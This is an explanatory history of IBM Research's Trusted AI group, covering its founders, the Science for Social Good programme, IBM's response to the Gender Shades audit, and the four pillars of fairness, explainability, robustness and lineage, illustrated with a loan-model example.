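# IBM Research's Trusted AI group: its founding and its four pillars

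## What was the Trusted AI group, and how did it form?

IBM Research is the research division of the technology company IBM. Its main laboratory is the Thomas J. Watson Research Center in Yorktown Heights, New York. Between about 2016 and 2018, two of its scientists, Aleksandra (Saška) Mojsilović and Kush Varshney, led an effort to combine scattered work on fairness, interpretability and safety into one programme on what an AI system needs before people can trust it. IBM called this work Trusted AI from about 2018 and later renamed it Trustworthy AI.

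The group settled on four properties of trustworthy AI, which IBM calls pillars. IBM Research India lists them in INDIAai's *What can you tell me about work on Trust in AI* as fairness, explainability, robustness, and "assurance or lineage". A fair system does not systematically disadvantage people because of a characteristic such as race or gender. An explainable system lets people understand why it produced an output. A robust system withstands attack and tampering. Lineage, which IBM later called transparency, is a record of how a system's makers built, tested, deployed and changed it, so that others can audit it.

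Mojsilović and Varshney came from a department that used statistics to help IBM run its own business, and neither started out as a specialist in trusted AI.

### The analytics department

Mojsilović is an electrical engineer. She received her doctorate from the University of Belgrade in 1997 and worked at Bell Laboratories from 1998 to 2000, according to The Next Web's *Aleksandra Mojsilovic*, an author biography. Her field was computer vision, which means getting computers to recognise what is in an image, and the timing was bad. She told the story in a joint interview with Varshney that Mohney published as *The Dawn of the Age of Data*: the dot-com crash ended the good years at Bell Labs, she got talking to some IBM people at a conference, and nobody then cared about computer vision. So in 2000 she joined IBM's mathematics department instead. There she worked on the company's internal problems,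 such as which sales were likely to come off and which clients might end their contracts. (She also put IBM Research at "probably" three thousand scientists or more, which gives some idea of how small a corner of it this was.)

Varshney arrived ten years later. He had studied electrical engineering at Cornell and was finishing a doctorate at MIT when Mojsilović saw his résumé and invited him to an interview. According to his online CV (Varshney, 2026), he started as a postdoctoral researcher in April 2010 and joined the permanent research staff that November. The department was then called Business Analytics and Mathematical Sciences, and he told Mohney that he did not even know the word "analytics" when he came. Years later, on the Humans of AI podcast episode *Pioneering AI Fairness and Decolonial Perspectives with Kush Varshney*, he said he was struck that Mojsilović's group used machine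 learning to make predictions about people, an application that had not occurred to him.

Those predictions were about employees and health insurance, judging by the publications and prizes listed in his CV. In 2012 Moninder Singh, Varshney, Mojsilović and four colleagues published a method for "proactively combating" voluntary attrition by predicting which employees were likely to resign, early enough for the company to act. IBM gave an internal award that year for applying the method in its "growth markets" unit. Other papers were about estimating employees' expertise or salespeople's productivity. In 2013 IBM gave Varshney an award for work on health-insurance exchanges for the insurer WellPoint. In 2015 he, Dennis Wei and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy published a paper on assessing risk in the health-insurance market, meaning how much the people in a market are likely to cost their insurer.

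That insurance paper, subtitled "Covariate Shift and k-Anonymity", already overlapped with the later programme. Covariate shift occurs when the people a model is used on differ from those in its training data, as when an insurer that knows its old customers starts selling to new ones. A data set has k-anonymity when every person's record looks the same as those of at least k − 1 others, which protects their privacy. Varshney had also been publishing with Dmitry Malioutov since 2013 on learning classification rules that a person can read, and in 2014 and 2015 he gave talks on applying such rules to workforce analytics. So some of the technical interests began as practical problems in predicting things about employees and patients, before they were described in terms of trust.

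### Why accuracy stopped being enough

Varshney told Humans of AI in December 2023 that his team came to understand that predictions about people greatly affect those people's lives, and "that's when the shift started happening" towards fairness, explainability and robustness. In IBM's profile of him as a 2024 Fellow (the company's highest technical rank), he traces the lesson to his early projects in human resources and health care, where he saw that "accurate predictions aren't enough".

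For example, a manager who learns from the attrition model that an employee will probably resign might offer her a raise or quietly stop investing in her. The model is equally accurate in both cases. Its accuracy also doesn't help an employee find out why the software flagged her, or whether it flags women more often than men.

Both statements are recollections from a man who had by then built a career on the conclusion, so they are probably tidier than the events. But there is also evidence from the time. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, a paper for a workshop in February of that year, separated predictions that can do people serious harm, such as a medical diagnosis, a loan decision or a prison sentence, from predictions of little consequence, such as which news story a web portal should put on top. He argued that minimising average error is enough only for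 the low-stakes kind. He added that he had drawn the distinction before, probably in a September 2015 paper listed on his CV with the subtitle "A Viewpoint on an Emerging Dichotomy", so the idea dates from 2015 or earlier. Whether the human-resources work caused it is harder to check, and in the IBM profile Varshney gives at least as much credit to volunteering for nonprofits, which he began in 2013.

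### When the group formed

IBM seems never to have announced the founding of a Trusted AI group, so its founding date has to be inferred from affiliations, job titles and prizes.

On the February 2016 paper, Varshney gave his affiliation as the Mathematical Sciences and Analytics Department. That name is close to the 2010 one, without "business", and does not mention AI or trust. He became a manager in December 2016. This promotion is the closest thing to a starting date for the group, although his CV does not name the team he managed.

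By the following year, the research had turned to fairness. In February 2017 he and Lav Varshney published a paper on how one kind of simplified decision-making leads to discrimination. In September he, Natesan Ramamurthy, Wei, Sameep Mehta and two others presented a machine-learning pipeline meant to enforce fairness policies. In December he and four coauthors, including first author Flavio Calmon, presented a method at NeurIPS, the field's largest conference, for altering data before training to prevent discrimination. He described it on IBM's research blog the same week.

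Official titles then began to reflect this work. In August 2018, when Mojsilović proposed that suppliers publish fact sheets about their AI services, VentureBeat's *IBM researchers propose factsheets for AI transparency* (2018) called her head of AI foundations at IBM Research. Varshney's CV lists an internal IBM award from 2018 for "Trust and Transparency for AI on the IBM Cloud" and another from 2019 called "Trustworthy AI". IBM does not usually give awards for work that has only just begun, so both suggest that a programme was already under way in 2017 or early 2018.

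The phrase "Trusted AI" first appears in Varshney's CV in the title of a demonstration on 2 December 2018, "Automatic Generation of Factsheets for Trusted AI in a Runtime Environment", where it describes the AI rather than a group of people. By April 2019 IBM was using it as a heading for the whole body of work, in slides that Curioni presented as *Trusted AI*. It is hard to find as the name of a team on an organisation chart. The unit that Mojsilović ran in 2018 was called AI Foundations. A later biography of Varshney from Marist, a college in New York State, describes him as leading the machine learning group in a department called "Foundations of Trustworthy AI", and gives a job title that he held between April 2020 and July 2023.

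"The Trusted AI group" is therefore a convenient label for a set of people and a line of research, and it may never have been the official name of any unit smaller than a programme. There is good evidence that the group formed between 2016 and 2018, but any more exact date would be a guess.

### Who belonged to it

Without an organisation chart, the best guide to the group's membership is who wrote papers together. Two of its main publications appeared in the same 2019 issue of IBM's research journal. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy, Hind and colleagues, 2019) proposed a standard document in which the supplier of an AI service reports the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins. The other paper presented AI Fairness 360, a software toolkit for finding and reducing bias. *FactSheets* has fourteen authors and the AI Fairness 360 paper has eighteen. Eight people are on both: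 Rachel Bellamy, Michael Hind, Stephanie Houde, Mehta, Mojsilović, Natesan Ramamurthy, John Richards and Varshney.

Some of these people had been around since the earlier analytics work. Natesan Ramamurthy wrote about workforce analytics with Varshney in 2013, and Singh, first author of the attrition paper, later co-wrote AI Fairness 360. Hind was first author of a January 2019 paper on teaching a model to explain its decisions, and he later wrote a short book on fairness with Varshney and Trisha Mahoney. Mehta, who had worked on the 2017 pipeline, wrote the preface to that 2019 journal issue on AI ethics with Varshney and Francesca Rossi. The work also extended beyond Yorktown Heights, since IBM Research India says in INDIAai that it co-led the development of AI Fairness 360.

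Author lists show who worked together, but not who reported to Mojsilović or Varshney and who was a colleague helping from another department.

### Gender Shades and IBM's reply

While the group was forming, IBM was publicly criticized for the kind of failure the group was studying. Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research had prompted the criticism by auditing software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph of their face.

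The standard collections of test photographs were mostly of light-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, made their own. They took official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the balance of men and women in parliament and for the range of skin colour. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step measure of skin type, and the researchers counted the upper three steps as darker and the lower three as lighter. In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++. These were the shares of faces that each service got wrong:

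| Group | IBM | Microsoft | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 34.7% | 20.8% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 12.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 7.1% | 1.7% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Everyone | 12.1% | 6.3% | 10.0% |

IBM had the worst overall figure and the widest gap between groups, at 34.4 percentage points. A customer who saw only the bottom row would not have known about the gap.

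Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the results by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent in quality and the members varied widely in skin colour. IBM's service still misclassified 33.1% of darker-skinned women there, compared with 1.6% of lighter-skinned men and none of the lighter-skinned women. They cautioned that darker skin might not be the whole explanation, since it could go along with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data.

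IBM responded with a written statement, which the researchers made public. Quartz's *If you're a darker-skinned woman, the best facial recognition software frequently thinks you're a man* quoted it at length. IBM said it had spent nine months working on a new version of the service with different training data. On a similar set of images, it said, the new version misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, "a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy". (The tenfold change was in the error rate. Accuracy for that group would have risen from about 65% to about 96%.) Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, said in the MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the new model used half a million images of "balanced types" and "isn't specifically a response to her paper".

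When outside auditors repeated the original test in August 2018, IBM's new service got about 17% of darker-skinned women wrong. That was half the old rate, but nearly five times the 3.5% IBM had reported. Much of the difference arose because IBM had counted only predictions in which its software was at least 99% confident.

IBM took up trusted AI before Gender Shades came out in February 2018. By then, the NeurIPS paper on preventing discrimination was already two months old and the safety paper was two years old. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traces IBM's exit from facial recognition partly to the study, but that was a decision about a product line. No one in Mojsilović and Varshney's group appears to have credited the study with changing their direction. It may well have made others at IBM more receptive to their work, though that is a guess.

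They took up the same problem within months. In the summer of 2018 Varshney mentored Vidya Muthukumar, a doctoral student from Berkeley, on a project called "Color Blind Neural Networks". That December she, Mojsilović, Varshney and seven others presented a "Rigorous Analysis of Racial Bias in Gender Classification" at a workshop in Montreal. They very likely had Gender Shades in mind.

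## What did Science for Social Good contribute?

The 2018 project "Color Blind Neural Networks" was part of Science for Social Good, an IBM Research programme that paired the company's scientists and visiting students with nonprofits. Mojsilović and Varshney founded the programme and ran it while they were putting Trusted AI together. The two efforts shared people and ideas, but it is less clear whether one grew out of the other.

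### How the programme began

Both founders had done charitable work before IBM had a programme for it. In October 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Mojsilović led the Ebola Open Data Jam. According to IBM Research, participants found and classified public data about the outbreak so that governments, aid agencies and researchers could use it freely. Varshney helped organise that event and a second one in February 2015.

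He had also been volunteering since August 2013 with DataKind, a nonprofit that connects data scientists with charities and other social organisations. One of his projects there was for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor households. In another, for Simpa Networks, he and his coauthors tried to predict which customers of pay-as-you-go solar power in rural India would keep up their payments.

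Sources date the start of the IBM programme anywhere from 2015 to 2017, mostly because they refer to different steps. Varshney's CV lists him as co-director from 2015, presumably when the planning began. In January 2016 he and Mojsilović advertised a "Social Good Fellowship", and the blog post *Signal boost* (2016) reprinted his announcement, in which he said they were still scoping projects. Six pilot projects followed that year, according to ZME Science (2017). These are probably the projects that Varshney's CV lists for six students in the summer of 2016, on subjects including the Zika virus, childhood diarrhoea and humanitarian crises. IBM launched Science for Social Good publicly in June 2017 with twelve projects, each tied to one or more of the United Nations' development goals. (Futurism (2017) dates the launch to 6 June and ZME Science to 7 June.) The best single start date is 2016,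 since the work began then.

### How a project worked

Before a fellow arrived, IBM's scientists and the partner organisation agreed on the objectives and expected outcomes, and IBM secured and cleaned the data. Graduate students then came for 12 weeks in the summer, and postdoctoral researchers for a year. Each worked with one or more IBM mentors. The founders insisted on arranging access to data first, presumably because a 12-week fellowship leaves little time for it. They had taken advice from DataKind and the University of Chicago, which were already active in the field.

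Varshney told Mohney that he saw each partnership as "a joint research arrangement", in which the nonprofit and IBM both brought expertise to an unsolved problem. He contrasted this with corporate charity programmes that give away existing technology. Mojsilović didn't think people would solve the world's problems by volunteering "a little bit of their time".

The arrangement suited a research laboratory because the fellows needed publishable results, so a charity that only needed a better database was presumably a poor fit. In one pilot, the team built a model to identify primate species that could carry Zika, and ZME Science reported that those species were then recommended for surveillance.

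### Finding poor villages from their roofs

The GiveDirectly project came before the IBM programme and was done through DataKind, but it shows what Varshney had learned by the time he helped design the fellowships.

GiveDirectly sends money by mobile phone to households in Kenya and Uganda, with no conditions on how they spend it. Finding poor villages took repeated visits because there was no official poverty data at village level. Its staff could use roof type as a shortcut, since families there usually buy a metal roof as soon as they can afford one. A village with mostly thatched roofs is therefore probably poor, and roofs are visible in satellite images.

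In *Targeting Direct Cash Transfers to the Extremely Poor* (2014), Abelson, Varshney and Sun described a system for counting thatch and metal roofs in free images from Google Maps. GiveDirectly's surveys recorded roof types, but the coordinates were too imprecise to match a surveyed home to a roof in an image. So ten volunteers spent a weekend clicking the roofs in 1,468 images and marking each one as thatch or metal.

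The software slid a small sample picture of a roof across each image and scored how well every spot matched. It tried a range of cut-offs for what counted as a match, because the two kinds of roof show up at different cut-offs, and recorded the colours at the matching spots. From these it estimated the number of roofs in each image and the share that were metal. Averaging the shares across each village, with more weight on images that had more roofs, gave a figure for ranking the villages.

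The paper reported that GiveDirectly had used the rankings in three Kenyan districts. Villages chosen this way had received, or were about to receive, more than $4 million, and the system had saved about 100 hours of work. The paper won the prize for best social good paper at KDD, a large data-mining conference.

The algorithm in DataKind's *Using Satellite Imagery to Find Villages In Need* was right 89.67% of the time in early tests, but its accuracy fell to about 22% in the field. Many thatched buildings turned out to be kitchens and sheds, which made villages look poorer than they were. The village boundaries, which the team had converted from PDF maps, were slightly out of place, and some images were too low-quality to use. GiveDirectly went back to census data and door-to-door visits.

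The two accounts are hard to reconcile completely. The most likely explanation is that the paper came out while the first payments were still going through, when the system was in use but it was too early to tell whether it had picked the right villages.

Even with better software, the method would soon have stopped working, because thatched roofs were much rarer in the next county where GiveDirectly worked. GiveDirectly's *how do we tell who is poor* reports that about 40% of households had thatched roofs in Siaya County, where it had worked before, but fewer than 3% did in Homa Bay County, where it went next. This kind of change is called dataset shift, and the covariate shift in the health-insurance work was one form of it.

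### Court fines in Alabama

The programme's best-documented later project looked for unfairness in a court's decisions. Every criminal conviction in Alabama brings some mix of fines, fees, court costs and restitution. Campaigners knew that this debt fell hardest on Black residents, but not which charges or groups accounted for it. In 2021 the judges of Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, agreed to take part in a project to find out. IBM's partners were Alabama Appleseed, an advocacy group, and the Center for Justice Innovation.

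Lara Yejas, Joshi and colleagues published the results in October 2024 as *Racial and Neighborhood Disparities in Legal Financial Obligations in Jefferson County, Alabama*. They started with about 27,000 cases from 2014 to 2019 and used defendants' addresses to add the income, education and racial make-up of their neighbourhoods. This left about 13,000 complete cases. They could not do this for people in jail or people the court had listed as "transient", so the study probably misses some of the poorest defendants.

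They described each defendant by seven characteristics. Six of these have two possible values, and a subgroup can include either value or both, which makes three choices for each. Age has three bands, and a subgroup can include one or more of them, which makes seven choices. That gives 3⁶ × 7 = 5,103 subgroups for every criminal charge. A researcher who checks them by hand will either miss problems or keep searching until a subgroup looks bad.

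IBM used a method called multidimensional subset scanning, which Varshney had learned about from colleagues at the company's Africa laboratory. The algorithm scores a subgroup by comparing the number of members who owe more than a given dollar threshold with the number expected. It changes the subgroup to raise the score until no single change would raise it further, so it may miss a subgroup with a higher score. The researchers ran the search separately for each of the 30 most common charges because a burglary and a bad cheque carry different fines.

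The largest disparity was in first-degree marijuana possession. Middle-aged Black men were 41% of the 194 people charged, but 85% of those who owed more than $2,337. The reported figure of "9.8 times more likely" is a ratio of odds; the ratio of rates is about eight. These figures imply that only one or two dozen people owed that much. Because the algorithm chose both the group and the threshold to maximize the contrast, a fresh set of cases would probably show a smaller gap. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since the algorithm consistently identified subsets of the Black population across the charges.

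The researchers were surprised to find that, among 800 people charged over bad cheques, middle-aged men from affluent, mostly white neighbourhoods were the group most likely to owe a lot, probably because they wrote bigger cheques. These men were only 5% of the people charged. Picard and Nelson report in *Crime and Garnishment* that the typical defendant was a Black woman in her forties, and that a $100 cheque typically grew into a debt of nearly $770. So a search for the highest fines can miss the people whom fines most often harm.

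The judges saw the findings in 2022, and the partners raised money for further research. Varshney told Humans of AI that the court was starting a pilot in which a defendant could pay $100 immediately and owe nothing more. A follow-up study used cases from 2018 to 2022. According to the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary, Black defendants owed $356 more than white defendants on average, and people who had incurred the state's 30% late-payment charge were 70% more likely to have an unpaid balance.

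In 2025 Alabama's legislature set up a commission to study court costs, according to PARCA's *Lower Fines and Fees Raise MORE Revenue than Higher Fines and Fees* (2025). The same year, the Trump administration cancelled a $2.5 million grant to extend the work to four other states, WBHM's *Court fees can pile up* (2025) reported. The study has had more influence than the roof counter, though it is still unknown whether the disparities have shrunk.

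Science for Social Good's share of the credit is also a little uncertain. The paper doesn't mention the programme. Varshney offered the study as an example of the programme's work, but called it "an outgrowth" that also involved one of IBM's business units.

### Did it lead to Trusted AI?

Varshney had worked out much of the case for Trusted AI before the first fellow arrived. He distinguished high-stakes from low-stakes predictions in *Data Science of the People, for the People, by the People* (Varshney, 2015), a conference paper from September 2015, and reused the distinction in his safety paper a few months later. His Type A predictions help a person make a decision with serious consequences for somebody else. Type B covers everything else, mostly software that acts by itself at large scale and low stakes.

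He argued that Type A needs several things besides accuracy. A web portal can average its errors over millions of readers, but a patient may get only one prediction, so the worst error matters more than the average one. A manager has to understand a model before trusting it. Varshney also asked for fairness, privacy, evidence about causes, and enough openness for outsiders to audit the work. Three of the later pillars are recognisable in this list, although robustness here meant limiting bad mistakes, not resisting attackers. The call for audits is close to the fourth, but he was thinking of open data and software more than of records of how a model was built.

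His more contentious claim was that researchers would not develop methods for Type A by practising on Type B. Claudia Perlich, chief scientist at an advertising firm, had said roughly the opposite, that advertising was the ideal place to try things out before taking them to medicine. Varshney replied with two cases from IBM. The health-insurance work resembled a known problem in targeted advertising, but the need for anonymity forced his team to invent a new technique. Managers using the employee-resignation model wanted rules they could read, and this was a key reason he worked on learning such rules.

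Both of those cases came from IBM's commercial work, and Varshney presented the charity work as a contrast. He wrote that, for a project that picked out villages from satellite images, he had used a model that nobody could interpret, because no human was reviewing the individual classifications. The example is awkward because choosing which villages get help matters a great deal to the people in them. His definition of Type A requires a human decision-maker as well as high stakes, so a consequential decision that software makes alone falls into Type B, where accuracy is supposed to be enough.

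The evidence from people and projects is stronger. Flavio Calmon and Dennis Wei, who worked on the 2017 method for preventing discrimination, also worked on the Zika project. Prasanna Sattigeri worked on two of the pilots and then on AI Fairness 360. In June 2017, Alexandra Olteanu wrote a paper with Varshney and Kartik Talamadupula on the limits of abstract evaluation metrics, using hate-speech detection as the test case. She later co-wrote the FactSheets paper, which asks suppliers to report how well their systems perform. Online hate speech was one of the programme's subjects, so Olteanu's work may be the most direct link between the programme and a pillar.

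By 2018, though, the group's work was also influencing the programme. Mojsilović and Varshney told Mohney that they planned to devote the programme's next set of projects to fairness, bias and discrimination in AI. Their colleagues had already been publishing on fairness since 2017. In the summer of 2018, Varshney's students worked on fair access to finance and on "Trusted Models and Results", as well as on skin colour. The next summer's topics included fairness in dermatology.

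Varshney's own account fits this. He credited the commercial work, but also told Humans of AI that he began volunteering "at the same time" and that the two later came together in the group's software. Science for Social Good gave the group a steady supply of talented students and of problems in which a wrong prediction would hurt someone. Trusted AI probably did not originate in the program, but without it the fairness work would probably have been slower and narrower.

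### Money, numbers and the end of the programme

The founders acknowledged a weakness in their model. Mojsilović told Mohney that making an algorithm might not cost much, but that running, scaling and supporting it took "massive investments", and she didn't think anyone had "completely figured out" the right business model for that. A fellowship covers only the less expensive work of building a prototype. The student leaves after 12 weeks, and the nonprofit may have nobody who can maintain what they built.

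Some of the prototypes have since become easy to replace. Around 2018, Varshney's team spent a couple of months building software for a human-rights organisation to label sentences according to the UN's development goals. In January 2023, he sat beside one of the organisation's staff while she did the same job with ChatGPT in five minutes.

The website Data Collaboratives counted 36 fellowships by September 2019, and Varshney estimated in late 2023 that the programme had done "probably close to 40 projects". Fellowships and projects are not directly comparable, but the figures suggest that much of the activity came in the first four years. The programme's projects with the Urban Institute and several smaller nonprofits were still winning outside awards in 2022.

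Varshney's CV lists him as co-director until 2023, and in his interview that year he spoke of a programme "that we ran for several years". The programme probably ended then, although IBM seems to have made no announcement and it may have continued for a while without him.

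## Where did the four pillars come from, and what does each require?

In 2015 Varshney listed what a high-stakes prediction needs besides accuracy, but he did not derive the list from anything. He tried to derive it a few months later in his 2016 workshop paper, "Engineering Safety in Machine Learning", where he checked ordinary machine learning against a definition of safety from the risk theorist Niklas Möller. He concluded that ordinary machine learning met only half of the definition.

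### Risk and uncertainty

By Möller's definition, making a system safer means reducing both the risk of harm and epistemic uncertainty about harm. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough. A gambler rolling a fair die faces risk because she doesn't know what she will roll, but she knows the odds. If she didn't know the odds either, because she lacked knowledge that someone could in principle get, she would face epistemic uncertainty.

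Machine learning handles risk well. The usual aim is a model with the lowest possible risk, which is

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)].

Here X is what the developer knows about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and Y is the true answer, such as whether she repays. The model is h, so h(X) is its prediction. The loss L measures how far the prediction is from the truth. E means the average over all the cases that could come up, with common cases counting for more. Nobody knows exactly how common each case is, so developers minimise the average loss over m past cases instead:

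(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)].

As m grows, this average approaches R(h), provided that the past cases come from the same population as the future ones.

The people a model is used on may differ from those it was trained on. For example, a bank might train a model on borrowers in one town and then use it to lend in another. Statisticians can correct for a difference between the towns if they know what it is, but often they don't. The bank couldn't learn what it is from another million records from the first town, because it also needs information about the second.

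Data from the right population can have gaps too. Suppose 10 of the bank's 10,000 past borrowers were self-employed. Being wrong about all ten adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the model's average error, so minimising the average does little to correct those mistakes. The prediction for the next self-employed applicant then depends mostly on assumptions built into that type of model. Even a model whose true risk is low can do badly on a small number of cases, which was Varshney's earlier point about patients.

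### Four strategies from engineering

In 2008, Möller and Sven Ove Hansson sorted the safety measures used in many industries into four strategies. Varshney later looked for a machine-learning version of each.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, as when an airship's designers leave out hydrogen. In machine learning, the hazard is a pattern in the training data that won't hold elsewhere. If people can understand how a model makes predictions, they can spot such a pattern and delete it. The model also learns fewer of these patterns if the developer uses only features that cause the outcome. Varshney accepted that either restriction might reduce accuracy on data like the training data.

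Safety reserves are the extra strength that engineers build into a structure in case the load is heavier than expected. Varshney wrote θ for whatever the developer doesn't know, such as which town the applicants will come from, and R*(θ) for the lowest risk that a model could achieve if the developer did know. The developer looks for the model h that makes the largest value of R(h, θ)/R*(θ) as small as possible, where R(h, θ) is the model's risk. Suppose the bank's model has an error rate of 10% in a town where the best possible is 8%, and 30% in a town where the best possible is 10%. The ratios are 1.25 and 3, so the developer needs to reduce the model's errors in the second town, even if few customers live there.

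He treated fairness as a reserve of the same sort, in which the expected harm to a protected group should not exceed the expected harm to everyone else by more than a set factor. His formula divided the protected group's expected harm by everyone else's and required a *minimum* of 4/5. This is backwards, because a group that suffered ten times the harm would pass. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016), a longer treatment published in a journal in 2017, changed the requirement to a maximum of 5/4.

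A system that fails safely, like an electrical fuse, does no damage when it stops working. A model can do this by declining to predict and passing the case to a person. Developers usually have it decline when a case is close to the line between yes and no. Varshney warned that this works only where there is plenty of data. An applicant unlike anyone in the bank's records may be far from the line, so the model looks sure of an answer that rests on almost nothing. He wanted such cases always to go to a person. (A person needs time, though, and Varshney and Alemzadeh noted that a system working in milliseconds can only shut itself down in some reasonable way.)

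Procedural safeguards, such as audits and posted warnings, are outside the core of the system. Varshney's procedural safeguards were interfaces that help non-specialists avoid mistakes in setting up a model, and open code and data that outsiders can inspect. He thought open code was not enough by itself because a model's behaviour depends just as much on its data.

### From safety to pillars

Two years later, the FactSheets proposal reused this scheme. *Increasing Trust in AI Services through Supplier's Declarations of Conformity* (Hind, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) had seven authors in its original version and fourteen in the well-known revision of February 2019. The original borrowed the term "supplier's declaration of conformity", which is a maker's own written assurance that a product meets a standard. It compared a customer's needs to the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. Accuracy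 is a basic need, like food and shelter. Next come safety, the prevention of unintentional harm, and security, the prevention of deliberate harm. Trust is a level higher and depends on openness about all of these.

Hind and colleagues placed fairness, explainability and dataset shift (which they called "concept drift") under safety, and explained each as a problem of epistemic uncertainty. They described bias, for instance, as a mismatch between the data a developer has and the data that a fairer world would have produced. They placed adversarial attacks under security and gave lineage its own heading.

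Mojsilović announced the proposal on IBM's blog on 22 August 2018, and her post is the earliest known statement of the four pillars. VentureBeat reported the same day that they were fairness, robustness, explainability and lineage. Mojsilović wrote, "Just like a physical structure, trust can't be built on one pillar alone." She argued that people won't trust a fair system that can't resist attack, or a secure one whose output they can't understand.

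This is plausible as a claim about what people *ought* to require but doubtful as a prediction about what they will trust, and the paper itself has counterexamples. Few passengers could explain an autopilot's decisions, yet Hind and colleagues observed that people trust autopilots, car brakes and laser eye surgery because these almost never go wrong.

The new list also had no pillar for dataset shift, the main worry of the 2016 paper. In *Can We Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, the industry analyst Bowles summarised IBM's robustness pillar as resistance to tampering and protection of the training data. A bank could satisfy all four pillars with a model that had stopped working because its customers had changed. Some at IBM read robustness more broadly. Ferreiro (2018), an IBM data architect, included human error and events that nobody had modelled. Slides from IBM Research (2021) later listed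 "distributional robustness", which means coping with changed data, separately from robustness against attack.

### What each pillar requires of a loan model

Suppose the invented bank's model approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 42 of every 100 from another. The most common check for *fairness* is the 80% rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that a group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of the rate for the best-treated group. The ratio here is 42/60, or 0.70, so the model fails. To pass, it would need to approve at least 48 of every 100 applicants from the second group.

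The rule compares favourable outcomes, whereas Varshney's formula compares expected harm, and the answer then depends on what counts as harm. He pointed out that an applicant wants the loan whether or not she can repay it, while the lender wants to approve only people who will repay. Suppose that in each group 12 of the refused applicants would in fact have repaid:

| What is compared | First group | Second group | Ratio | Limit | Result |
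|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | at least 0.80 | Fails |
| All refusals, as harms | 40 | 58 | 1.45 | at most 1.25 | Fails |
| Refusals of people who would have repaid, as harms | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | at most 1.25 | Passes |

Hind and colleagues likewise wrote that there is "no immutable 80% rule" that applies regardless of context.

*Explainability* requires that the bank can say why the model refused somebody. If the model is a short scorecard, a loan officer can read the whole thing. She might notice that it awards points for having a landline, which predicted repayment in the old data only because older customers tended both to have landlines and to repay, and ask for its removal. If the model is a large neural network, the bank can add separate software that estimates which facts led to the refusal. Curioni showed one such technique, which explains an output by what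 is present and what is missing. For example, an image is a "3" because it has curves and lacks a dash. For a refused loan, the explanation might be that the applicant had missed two payments and had no savings account.

An explanation added to a model is less reliable than a readable scorecard. Varshney and Alemzadeh did not count it as inherently safe design because it is not the rule the model uses. Judging when an explanation is good enough is also hard. Hind and colleagues noted that different people need different explanations, and that there may never be a satisfactory way to measure how understandable a model is.

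To check *robustness*, a tester looks for the smallest change to an application that turns a refusal into an approval. The change must leave the applicant's finances as they were, because actually paying off a debt ought to change the decision. If splitting one debt across two accounts is enough, fraudsters will probably find out. Ferreiro gave the average size of the smallest change over many cases as a practical measure. A tester who has the model's internals can calculate which input moves the score most. One who sees only the scores can estimate this by submitting slightly altered applications, and there are slower methods for one who sees only yes or no. Hind and colleagues also wanted suppliers to consider attackers who plant false records in the training data, or who extract private information by sending the service many queries.

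*Lineage* matters when the applicant complains a year later, by which time the bank may have retrained the model several times. Hind and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to find the exact version in use on any past date, its training data and settings, the reason for each retraining, and how its accuracy and safety measures had changed since. The appropriate people might also need to reproduce an old decision. The record might show that the approval ratio was 0.85 until March, when the bank retrained the model on applications from a new broker. Only this record would show when the unequal treatment found by the other checks began and where to look for the cause.

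### The fourth pillar

IBM's researchers agreed on the first three pillars much sooner than on the fourth. Ferreiro's slides, from September 2018 or later, listed lineage as the fourth. In October 2018, Mojsilović replaced it with safety in *We need to build AI systems we can trust*, an article in The Next Web. One of her examples was an AI that calls for a person when it meets a completely new situation, which is Varshney's safe failure. She also mentioned safety labels for AI, so documentation had become part of safety.

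By April 2019 Curioni's fourth pillar was transparency. A month later the IBM researcher David Piorkowski gave a talk about five pillars, according to GarysGuide's *Pillars of Trusted AI* (2019), an event listing. His last two were "assurance" and "the AI lifecycle". Slides from IBM dating from about the middle of 2019 went back to lineage. Pin-Yu Chen then spoke of transparency at AI World's *Making Artificial Intelligence Trustworthy Seminar*, apparently in October 2019. (The programme gives his affiliation as IBM's "Trusted AI Group", so by then at least one researcher was using the phrase as the name of a team.)

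Most of this was relabelling. Ferreiro put the question "Is it accountable?" under lineage, and Curioni put it under transparency. But the two words differ slightly in meaning. Lineage is a record that the bank keeps, and transparency requires the bank to show that record to somebody, so a bank can have lineage without transparency.

### Objections to the framing

The loan table shows that reasonable definitions of fairness can disagree about the same model. Hind and colleagues acknowledged that some of them provably conflict, so better engineering will not always satisfy them all. *Building Trust In Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a Columbia University journal that presented IBM's approach, recommended picking the notion of fairness that best suits the application. That is sensible, but someone has to make the choice, and it isn't purely technical. IBM's *Foundations of trustworthy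 AI*, a guide for businesses, conceded that each pillar has several possible measures "with differing policy consequences". A FactSheet at least includes a question about which measures the supplier checked, so a customer can see what the supplier chose.

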